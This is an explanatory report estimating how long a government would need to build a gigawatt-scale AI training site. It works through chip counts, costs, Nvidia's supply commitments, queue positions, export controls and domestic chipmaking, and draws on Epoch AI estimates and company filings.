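# How long a government would need to build a gigawatt-scale AI training site, and what industry it would take

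## What has to be built, and what "without commercial partners" can mean

An AI training site is a campus full of specialised computers where companies develop large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training a model is one very long calculation over a huge body of text, images and other data, shared among many thousands of processors working at the same time. The largest campuses passed one gigawatt of electrical capacity in 2026. A gigawatt is roughly Seattle's average electricity use, and a site of that size costs about $30 billion.

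Private companies own all of the largest AI training sites. How fast a government could build one depends on what the job includes and how much of it the government wants to do with its own staff and factories. People who talk about a state doing this "without commercial partners" are often vague about how much it would do itself.

### The parts of a training site

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, permits and company filings, counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other (usually under 10 kilometres apart), share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware made for AI. Such a campus needs accelerators, a network, a power supply, cooling and buildings.

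Accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI training. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but Google makes TPUs, Amazon makes Trainium and Huawei makes Ascend. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network parts, and servers are mounted in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs. It is a little over two metres tall, covers about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

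Builders pack accelerators close together and connect the racks with switches and cable because the chips constantly exchange partial results during training, and a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. A campus with many chips and a poor network can still handle users' queries or run many small training jobs at once, but it will run one very large job badly. The largest data center is therefore not necessarily the largest training cluster, as Epoch AI notes. Several campuses can also work together as one cluster, though this is uncommon and operators have shown it only at a smaller scale.

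Power comes from the public grid, from generating plants on or near the site, or from both. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records a 200-megawatt substation, a gas plant beside the second building, and a newer one-gigawatt substation that did not look complete until July 2026. Backup generators, usually diesel, cover outages. The plans for one data center Amazon is building for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, include 238 of them.

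Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack becomes heat. Fans cannot remove it fast enough at these densities, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer halls. Outside, some sites use chillers, which work like big refrigerators, together with towers where water evaporates. Others use air-cooled chillers, which blow air over the refrigerator coils and use much less water but more electricity. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses none of this outdoor equipment and cools its servers directly with air. That works because Amazon's chips run at fairly low power, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as densities rise.

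Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of computing equipment, on 875 acres (3.5 square kilometres). New Carlisle has eighteen in operation and fourteen more on the way. Among the campuses Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

### How to measure a site

Companies often announce a site's size in megawatts without saying whether they mean GPU, server, IT or facility power. The GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Server power also includes the other parts inside the servers. IT power covers all the computing hardware, adding the switches between servers and the machines that manage them. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

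The ratio of facility power to IT power has a name in the industry, power usage effectiveness or PUE. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The default peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak PUE compares capacities, and it is the figure needed to size a substation. Companies tend to publish an annual average PUE, which is lower because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Google's average in 2025 was 1.09.

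Megawatts also reveal little about how much computing a site can do, since chips differ so much. The common unit for that is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier training runs use, and takes the H100's peak as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

H100e = the site's total peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

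One Blackwell GPU equals about 2.5 H100e by this measure, which counts only peak arithmetic speed. Memory, network speed and software determine how much of that peak a training run reaches, so two sites with the same H100e can perform quite differently.

### The largest sites in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had New Carlisle in first place with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 946, and Abilene with about 824. The order did not last the month. Epoch AI has since raised Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, to 1,246 megawatts. With that change the top five look like this:

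| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's.

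All of these are estimates. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For New Carlisle that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the ranking of the top three is uncertain. Some entries rest on better evidence than others. SpaceX disclosed chip counts and power for Colossus 2 in a stock-market filing, and Oracle told investors in September how many megawatts it had delivered at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the newest buildings using a rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished, and adds some months for commissioning.

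Epoch AI had six sources of different kinds for the facility power of one building at Abilene. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Eight such buildings come to about 1.18 gigawatts. At the default ratios, New Carlisle comes to about 1.24 gigawatts and Colossus 2 to about 1.74. Only these three campuses are clearly gigawatt-class by facility power.

There may be others that nobody has spotted. Epoch AI covers 99 sites with 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, which it estimates is 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Most are in the United States. Epoch searches hardest for the biggest sites, so it is unlikely to have missed one of those. The most likely omission is a large campus outside the United States.

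By 2028 the largest sites should be about twice as big. The largest under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that it will hold 4.5 million H100e and cost $85.7 billion. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 megawatts in early 2028, and Stargate New Mexico, another OpenAI site, 1,750 megawatts later that year. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 megawatts in 2027.

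Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how uncertain these dates are. The ranking of 6 November projected 1,632 megawatts there in 2028. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 1,117 megawatts at the end of 2028 and 2,064 at the end of 2029, because its later dates follow the local utility's schedule for new gas plants.

### A bill of quantities for one gigawatt

How many chips does a gigawatt of facility power need? The calculation takes three divisions.

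IT power is facility power divided by peak PUE, so a 1,000-megawatt site has 833 megawatts of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, 769 at 1.3, and 714 at 1.4.

Dividing IT power by 1.14, the ratio of IT power to server power that Epoch AI uses for all chips, then leaves between 627 and 731 megawatts for the servers.

The last step is to divide by the server power per accelerator, which can be estimated from real sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a filing in which SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors on about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each, and a second of 110,000 newer GB300 processors on 220 megawatts, or 2.0 kilowatts each. A building at Abilene has about 50,000 GB200s on 103 megawatts of IT power, which works out at 1.8 kilowatts of server power each.

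Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module with two GPUs, but companies that announce a number of GB200s usually mean single GPUs. Mistaking those GPUs for modules can double the order. The counts below are single GPUs.

| Per gigawatt of facility power | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Server power per GPU (kW) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| IT power (MW) | 714 | 769 | 833 |
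| Server power (MW) | 627 | 675 | 731 |
| Blackwell GPUs | 313,000 | 353,000 | 405,000 |
| Racks of 72 | 4,400 | 4,900 | 5,600 |
| Computing capacity (H100e) | 0.8 million | 0.9 million | 1.0 million |
| Capital cost | $27 billion | $29 billion | $32 billion |

A one-gigawatt site would therefore hold about 350,000 GPUs, give or take 50,000, each needing about 2.8 kilowatts of facility power. The figures for whole campuses agree fairly well. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 GPUs in June 2026 on what would be 1.3 gigawatts of facility power, or some 330,000 per gigawatt, and Abilene has about 340,000 per gigawatt. This checks the arithmetic more than it independently tests the estimate, because the power per chip came from the same two campuses.

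A more optimistic planner could use the average PUE instead of the peak. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents an older dataset, cites an average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023. Using that average would raise the high figure to about 425,000 GPUs, but the site would have too little cooling on the hottest days.

A gigawatt site would need seven buildings like those at Abilene. Epoch AI estimated that 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 could support 200 megawatts, so a site with 769 megawatts of IT power and the same cooling would need about 465 chillers.

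The choice of chip changes these quantities far more than the choice of PUE does. At New Carlisle, nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips ran on 398 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, 769 megawatts would power almost a million chips but deliver only about 580,000 H100e. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 112,000 Ascend chips on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Scaled up to 769 megawatts, that is about 510,000 chips and 370,000 H100e. (This may slightly understate what Huawei's chips can deliver, as Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks there are in use.) With later chips, the buildings that Microsoft plans to open at Fairwater in 2028 should get about 2.4 million H100e out of each gigawatt of IT power, twice what the first building gets. A state that places its order in 2027 for delivery in 2028 could therefore get much more computing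 power from the same electricity than it would with earlier chips.

The capital cost per gigawatt depends on which power is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch's current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. The two figures are nearly equivalent, because a gigawatt of server power corresponds to 1.14 gigawatts of IT power, which makes the older figure $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Applying the $44 billion to IT power without converting it overstates the cost by about a sixth. Per gigawatt of facility power, both figures come to about $30 billion.

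That number is less certain than the narrow range in the table suggests. Epoch AI uses one price per watt for every site, regardless of chips or location, on the grounds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. It acknowledges that negotiated hardware prices, local wages and tax breaks change the real cost a great deal. Its published costs for individual campuses come from the same model, so they cannot confirm it. Its list of what the price covers also omits power stations, so a state that builds its own generation should probably budget for that separately.

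### How fast the target moves

A gigawatt site is large by today's standards, but the record has been rising quickly. In August 2024 the largest AI data center was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 megawatts of IT power and about 80,000 H100e of computing capacity. Colossus 2 now has five times the power and eighteen times the computing capacity. Epoch AI fitted a trend line through the successive record-holders and found that the record for power at one site has doubled about every ten months, and the record for computing capacity about every seven months.

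The two rates are consistent. Doubling every ten months is growth of 2.3 times a year, and doubling every seven months is 3.3 times a year. The ratio between them is about 1.4, close to the 40% a year by which AI hardware has been getting more energy-efficient.

The computing trend is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI refitted it a thousand times, varying the data at random within its error bands, most results showed growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

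The record also seems likely to grow more slowly for a while. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to go much beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion would bring the record back to the trend. At the end of October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, and Hyperion's first large block has moved from January 2028 to the end of that year. The biggest site now due by mid-2028 is Fairwater Wisconsin. If it opens on time with 4.5 million H100e, the record will have doubled about every eleven months since November 2026.

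Projections of this kind miss anything not yet announced, and the builders keep raising their plans. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX now aims for about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, up from the 10 gigawatts it planned two months earlier. They had identified more than 9 gigawatts of it. The company's total is spread over many sites, but some of them could become very large.

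In either case, a one-gigawatt site with 0.9 million H100e is already smaller than Colossus 2, and a slow project will fall further behind during construction.

### Five levels of independence

Governments already use a great deal of computing, and they get it in quite different ways. At one end of the scale, a state owns none of the computing infrastructure it uses. At the other, its own industry makes the chips.

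1. The state rents computing from private companies, as the US Defense Department does under the cloud contracts it signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022.
2. The state supplies land, and a private developer builds, owns and runs the site. The US Department of Energy took this route in 2025, when it picked four of its own properties, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to offer to AI data center developers.
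3. The state owns the site, and contractors build and run it. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge belongs to the Department of Energy, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it and a nonprofit contractor runs the laboratory around it.
4. The state's own agencies build and run the site but buy the chips and equipment. China's National University of Defense Technology did this with Tianhe-1A, a supercomputer it built in 2010 around Intel and Nvidia processors.
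5. State-controlled industry makes the chips as well, as in the Soviet Union, whose Elbrus computers ran on circuits from state factories.

Real projects do not always fit a single level. Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, has elements of levels 2 and 3. G42, a company with close ties to the ruling family, owns the chips, while OpenAI is the user and the technology is American. Smaller states with money and land but no chip industry may well end up with similar arrangements.

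Building a site "without commercial partners" usually means level 3 or 4. At levels 1 and 2, a private company still owns the machines and could, within its contract, decide who uses them, which such proposals are usually meant to avoid. Almost no government could achieve level 5. That leaves a site the state owns and controls, and the disagreement is over who does the work.

At level 3, "without commercial partners" is about control. Private firms would still design the halls, pour the concrete, install the racks and probably keep them running, but the government would own the site and decide what runs on it. At level 4 the phrase is closer to literal, but the state still depends on commercial suppliers. Of the $29 billion in the middle estimate, about $20 billion goes on servers and network hardware, which a level 4 state buys from the same few firms as everyone else. Much of the other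 $9 billion goes on generators, chillers and transformers, which also come from commercial manufacturers. The state takes over construction, operation and management. That could matter a lot for secrecy and control, though it affects a fairly small part of the spending.

Level 5 changes how much has to be built. The nearest operating example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, though Huawei is formally a private company. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e there. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its researcher Ben Cottier put this at 7% of Colossus 2 in early November, and with the later figure for Colossus 2 it is nearer 5%. A state that relied on chips like Huawei's current ones would need about 2.4 gigawatts of facility power to match one gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs. It would also need over a million accelerators, compared with about 350,000 from Nvidia.

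## Buying the accelerators

At level 3 or 4, a state waits in the same queue for chips as every other buyer. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on sale but owns none of the factories that make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors, three other firms make the memory, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the servers. The lead time, the time between ordering equipment and receiving it, therefore depends on a chain of factories in several countries.

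### From silicon wafer to working rack

TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across. An advanced wafer takes three to five months to process because it goes through more than a thousand steps, most of them one after another. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, uses TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. It began shipping in volume in the autumn of 2026, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026).

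Meanwhile, other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data much faster than ordinary memory can. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume. They need more than six months to turn a blank wafer into a finished stack, so the memory usually takes longer to make than the processor.

Advanced packaging then joins the processors and the HBM into one accelerator. TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia with a process called CoWoS, and two packaging companies, Amkor and SPIL, are adding capacity. The finished package sits on a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board that only a few companies can make at this quality.

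Foxconn and its competitors mount the accelerators on boards, fit the boards into servers and the servers into racks, and test each rack. Finished racks usually travel by air. At the site, technicians connect power, coolant and network cables and run test calculations to find faulty parts. The large cloud companies got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous system, Grace Blackwell, according to SiliconANGLE's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026).

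Manufacturers seldom publish times for a particular product. Apart from the last row, the figures below are typical for the industry.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Processor wafers (TSMC) | 3–5 months, alongside HBM |
| HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | 6–7 months |
| Advanced packaging and chip testing | 1–2 months |
| Server and rack assembly | 1–2 months |
| Shipping | 1–2 weeks |
| Installation and testing on site | 1–2 months |
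| Total | about 9–13 months |

The total leaves out the time to make the wafers because TSMC makes them at the same time as the memory firms make the HBM. It also assumes that every factory has room for the order, which is rarely true now.

Memory looks like the scarcest item in late 2026. In its August filing, Nvidia described its supply commitments as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities". The research firm SemiAnalysis also attributes most of the recent growth in those commitments to memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*). Costs are rising too. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% this quarter, and it has revised its pricing for the coming year because of higher costs (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

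Packaging and substrates are also in short supply. Nvidia is paying suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts to expand, and has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain. The extra supply should arrive between 2027 and 2028, according to Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

### How much of 2027 is already committed

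Nvidia reports in some detail what it has ordered from its own suppliers. In November 2025 these commitments came to $50.3 billion, according to the company's finance commentary, which Boardroom Alpha carries. They reached $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, nearly eight times the figure of a year before. (Tom's Hardware put the rise in a single quarter at almost $250 billion. The filings show $160 billion for the largest quarterly rise, from April to July.)

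The August filing breaks down the July total by fiscal year. Nvidia's fiscal year 2028 runs from February 2027 to January 2028, so it nearly matches calendar 2027.

| Period | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | $87 billion |
| February 2028 to January 2029 | $88 billion |
| Later | $12 billion |

The $87 billion that Nvidia had committed for 2027 by July would cover about two-fifths of the cost of making that year's products. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring it to roughly $740 billion. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会*, a Chinese translation of the November earnings call, gives the expected gross margin for that year as 72% to 73%, so making the goods would cost Nvidia about $200 billion. If the 2027 commitments have since grown in line with the total, they now cover about 60%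 of that. This is a rough calculation, since Nvidia will make some of the products it sells in early 2027 from parts it bought in 2026.

Some of these agreements are not firm orders. Nvidia lets suppliers buy materials in advance according to criteria it sets, and it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places a firm order, although changes may cost it money. Nvidia executive Colette Kress told investors in November that the agreements now run to the end of the decade.

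The memory firms also sell far ahead. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had sold all of its 2026 output, and by December Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. If the pattern has held this year, little 2027 HBM is left for a new chip designer or a government's own accelerator project.

Most of the chips Nvidia makes already have a likely buyer, although it can sell them to anyone, including a government. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, and smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The first customers to receive Vera Rubin racks include CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Cloud companies also have $2.5 trillion of signed business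 still to deliver, up from $2 trillion three months earlier, and they need chips for much of it.

Some buyers have secured supply for even longer. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will rent about 4.25 gigawatts. In return, the site will use only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions. The first of its nine phases should open in the 12 months starting February 2028. A government buying accelerators at the same time would compete with customers whose rent Nvidia has partly guaranteed.

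Other chip designers also have large buyers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to take six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years, and Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's advance buying leaves its rivals short of capacity at TSMC. If so, a state would probably not get its chips much sooner by turning to one of those rivals.

### One gigawatt as a share of output

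The model site in the previous section needs about 350,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 4,900 racks. Chipmakers report sales in dollars and seldom publish unit counts, so it is easiest to compare the site's needs with their sales by value.

The site's servers and network would cost about $20 billion at Epoch AI's prices. On Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, Huang put the company's own sales at about $30 billion per gigawatt for Grace Blackwell, and higher for Rubin (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The two figures agree if Huang was counting server power instead of facility power. The calculation below uses both figures.

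Nvidia's data center revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter to April, $89.0 billion in the quarter to July and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. The company expects total revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January. If data centers bring in the usual 93% of that, data center revenue for the year will be about $393 billion. The same share of the forecast for the following year is about $690 billion.

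World output is harder to measure, because Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips instead of selling them. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. The table assumes that Nvidia also accounts for 60% of current production.

| One gigawatt of facility power as a share of | Year to January 2027 | Year to January 2028 |
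|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output, at $20 billion | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Nvidia's output, at $30 billion | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| World output | 3–5% | 2–3% |

A gigawatt would take between 5% and 8% of what Nvidia sells in a year at today's rate. The figures for the following year are lower partly because Nvidia is raising its prices as well as its output, so they make the order look somewhat easier to fill than it would be. In October Nvidia was selling about $8.3 billion of data center products a week, and at that rate the order equals about two and a half to three and a half weeks of production.

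Nvidia could fill a one-gigawatt order without adding production capacity, though a smaller supplier would struggle. The order would equal about a third to a half of what Nvidia sold to the largest cloud companies combined last quarter, so those companies would notice if it all came out of their deliveries.

### The wait at the back of the queue and at the front

If a government signed an order in December 2026 and got no special treatment, its first racks would come from production that starts after it signs, and would be running nine to thirteen months after signature. If Nvidia then gave it 5% of the output it plans on average for 2027, the order would take another seven to ten months to fill. The last rack would start running 16 to 23 months after signature, between spring and late autumn 2028.

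The most uncertain part of this estimate is the share of supply a new buyer would get. On the November call, Kress said that Nvidia charges all customers the same price and allocates supply mainly by whether a customer's site is ready and its money is in place. A state with a finished hall, a working power supply and an approved budget could therefore move past buyers who signed earlier but are still waiting for a substation. A state with only a signed contract and an empty field might wait longer than 23 months, but the delay would come from the unbuilt site rather than the chip supply.

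A government at the front of the queue would take racks already leaving the factory, so it would wait only for the factory to finish enough of them, and for shipping and installation.

| Position in the queue | Share of Nvidia's output | Time until the last rack is running |
|---|---|---|
| Back | 5%, after a full production cycle | 16–23 months |
| Front | 10%, from current production | 7–11 months |
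| Front | 25%, from current production | 3.5–6 months |

All three rows assume that the halls are finished and that the site can install racks as fast as they arrive. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the largest cloud companies were each deploying nearly 1,000 racks a week. At that pace, 4,900 racks would take about five weeks. A government team without those companies' experience would probably be much slower, and if so, taking more than a quarter of Nvidia's output would only leave racks waiting in warehouses.

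The wait also affects which hardware the government receives. Nvidia plans to release a new design every year, with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A government that ordered now for 2028 would probably receive racks that did not exist when it designed the building. Newer racks tend to draw more power and need more cooling, so the designers would have to allow for hardware whose exact specifications they did not yet know.

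### Paying more

Offering Nvidia a higher price may not help much if the company keeps to its policy of charging everyone the same. A government could instead pay for new capacity in exchange for a share of it, as Nvidia does with its suppliers. But Nvidia expects the capacity it is financing to arrive only between 2027 and 2028, and a government that started today would presumably get its capacity later.

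A government can get chips sooner by buying them from companies that already have them or are about to receive them. Rental prices give a rough idea of what those companies might charge. Some customers who renewed multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, paid up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney. Rents for the B300, a recent Blackwell model, have risen more than 60% since its launch. A 60% premium would add about $12 billion to a $20 billion order. However, purchase prices need not rise as much as rents, and a company with customers waiting might refuse to sell even at that premium.

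At level 3 or 4 the state would also need to own the chips it buys free of other claims. Many chips in smaller cloud companies' data centers are collateral for loans, so the state would have to settle with the lenders as well as the owner.

### Taking over other buyers' orders

A government can also ask a company to give up its place in the queue. This is quicker than a new order because the chips are already in production. The company would lose computing it had planned on and may have promised to its own customers, so it would want more compensation than the price of the chips.

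The United States could go further and put a priority rating on its order under the Defense Production Act, which would oblige Nvidia to fill it before other orders. No other country has that power over an American company. Britain or Germany could perhaps press firms with operations on their territory, but far fewer racks are on order for any one European country than for Texas.

Racks for a particular hall arrive on a schedule that matches its power and cooling, so a government that took over another buyer's order without a hall of its own would have to take over the building too. For the largest American campuses, taking over both might even be simpler. The state would buy a project already under construction, along with its chips, and finish it with the same contractors. It would then own the site, as at level 3, though it would have built rather little of it.

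### Chips already installed

The world has an estimated 37 million H100e of accelerators. The 20.4 gigawatts that Epoch AI covers are about 46% of the total, which implies about 44 gigawatts worldwide (range 26 to 68) if the other sites use power about as efficiently. The estimate applies the ratio at the five largest sites, about 0.84 million H100e per gigawatt of facility power, to the whole world. It is probably a little high, because smaller sites tend to have older chips.

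Sales figures give a similar estimate. Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100e at the end of 2025 and found it was doubling about every seven months. Eleven more months at that rate would bring it to about 45 million. The model site's 0.9 million H100e is between 2% and 2.5% of the total on either estimate.

In a 2025 survey of large AI computer clusters, Epoch AI found that companies owned about 80% of the capacity, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. About 75% of the capacity was in the United States and 15% in China. A few companies hold most of the American share, so a government with power over them could easily find the accelerators. Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene each have more computing capacity than the model site.

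Washington could therefore get a gigawatt's worth of chips by taking control of a single campus, without moving the hardware. The campus would be running within weeks if the owner's staff stayed. No other government could do the same. China would need eleven campuses the size of Horinger, its largest known site.

The machines that governments already own would contribute little. The US Department of Energy's three largest supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, have about 145,000 accelerators in total. These are older than Blackwell, come from two manufacturers and mostly run scientific simulations, including simulations of nuclear weapons, which the government is unlikely to want to stop. In Europe, Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, Switzerland's Alps nearly 11,000 and Britain's Isambard-AI about 5,400. Each chip is equivalent to roughly one H100e, so the three European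 machines together have about 40,000 H100e, or less than 5% of the model site.

A European state could instead try to buy or seize privately owned chips on its territory. It would find more of them than in its public supercomputers, but they would be scattered across many halls and owners. To combine them into one training cluster, the state would have to shut the machines down, drain the coolant, move them and connect them to a new network, which could take several months even with a suitable hall waiting. Older air-cooled servers are easier to move than liquid-cooled racks, but they do less computing for the same power.

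Kress told investors that every cloud company Nvidia supplies was fully using its Nvidia hardware. Any rack a government took from these companies would come from a paying customer, perhaps a hospital, a bank, or an AI company whose models the government itself uses.

### Export controls

This assumes the seller is allowed to deliver. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators, and because the leading chips rely on American designs, software and tools, its rules also cover chips made in Taiwan. Since October 2023 it has required a licence for sales to several dozen countries, including China, Russia, Vietnam and the Gulf states. The same requirement applies to sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever the chips would go.

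Buyers in Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea or India generally need no licence, so their only problem is the queue for chips. American officials must agree to each large order from countries such as Vietnam and the Gulf states, with a presumption of approval. For the best chips, they apply a presumption of refusal to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

The Gulf states have come closest to a gigawatt under this system. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a campus near Abu Dhabi that could grow to five gigawatts. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips each, a tenth of what one gigawatt needs. The approvals carried security and reporting conditions.

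China can buy a little more than it could in 2025. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Total sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and buyers must accept outside testing and other conditions. A Chinese site would need 900,000 H200s, each counted as one H100e, to match a gigawatt of Blackwell chips, and about 1.7 gigawatts of facility power to run them. Few such sales seem likely, since Nvidia assumes no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January.

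American lawmakers say chips have also reached restricted buyers through third countries. US Representative Ro Khanna planned to ask Huang whether he knew that Nvidia's top chips were in data centers bound for China by way of Singapore, according to Voltgrid News' *Khanna to Press NVIDIA's Huang on Kang Wei and Singapore Chip Route* (2026). Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls in November. If officials check sales through Southeast Asia more closely in response, honest buyers there would probably wait longer.

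The rules are also unstable. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a plan that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced GPUs each over two years, roughly a twentieth of what the model site needs, unless they got special approval. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In November 2026 Eastmoney listed new American export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia. A government that needs a licence should expect to add something like six months to the waiting times above, and the rules could change again after it signs and before the last rack arrives.

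## Making the chips at home

A state that cannot get an export licence, or does not want to depend on one, has to make its own accelerators, which is level 5. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from China, the only country attempting it on a large scale under export controls.

### What a state would need

Chipmaking starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Chipmakers label each process generation in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. From about 5 nanometres down, factories rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on some 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. An industry consortium began commercial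 EUV development in 1997, and TSMC first made 5-nanometre chips with the machines in 2020.

The older method, immersion lithography, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a thin layer of water that sharpens the pattern. A factory can use it to make 7-nanometre chips, and slightly more advanced ones, by exposing the same layer several times. The extra exposures are slow and spoil more chips. ASML has almost 99% of the market for these machines too.

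Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel run factories at the leading edge. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, started in 2000 and was shipping 7-nanometre chips by 2022.

HBM also comes from three firms, and the main newcomer is CXMT, a Chinese company that started in 2016. A press report on SemiWiki describes it as the only Chinese firm to have mass-produced DRAM, the ordinary memory that HBM makers stack. In August 2026, ten years after it started, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of HBM in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024 and has since moved on to the next generation, according to The Investor.

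Advanced packaging has more suppliers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and SPIL. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. A new plant still takes around four years. Amkor announced one in Arizona in 2023 and SK Hynix announced an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2024, both with production planned for 2028.

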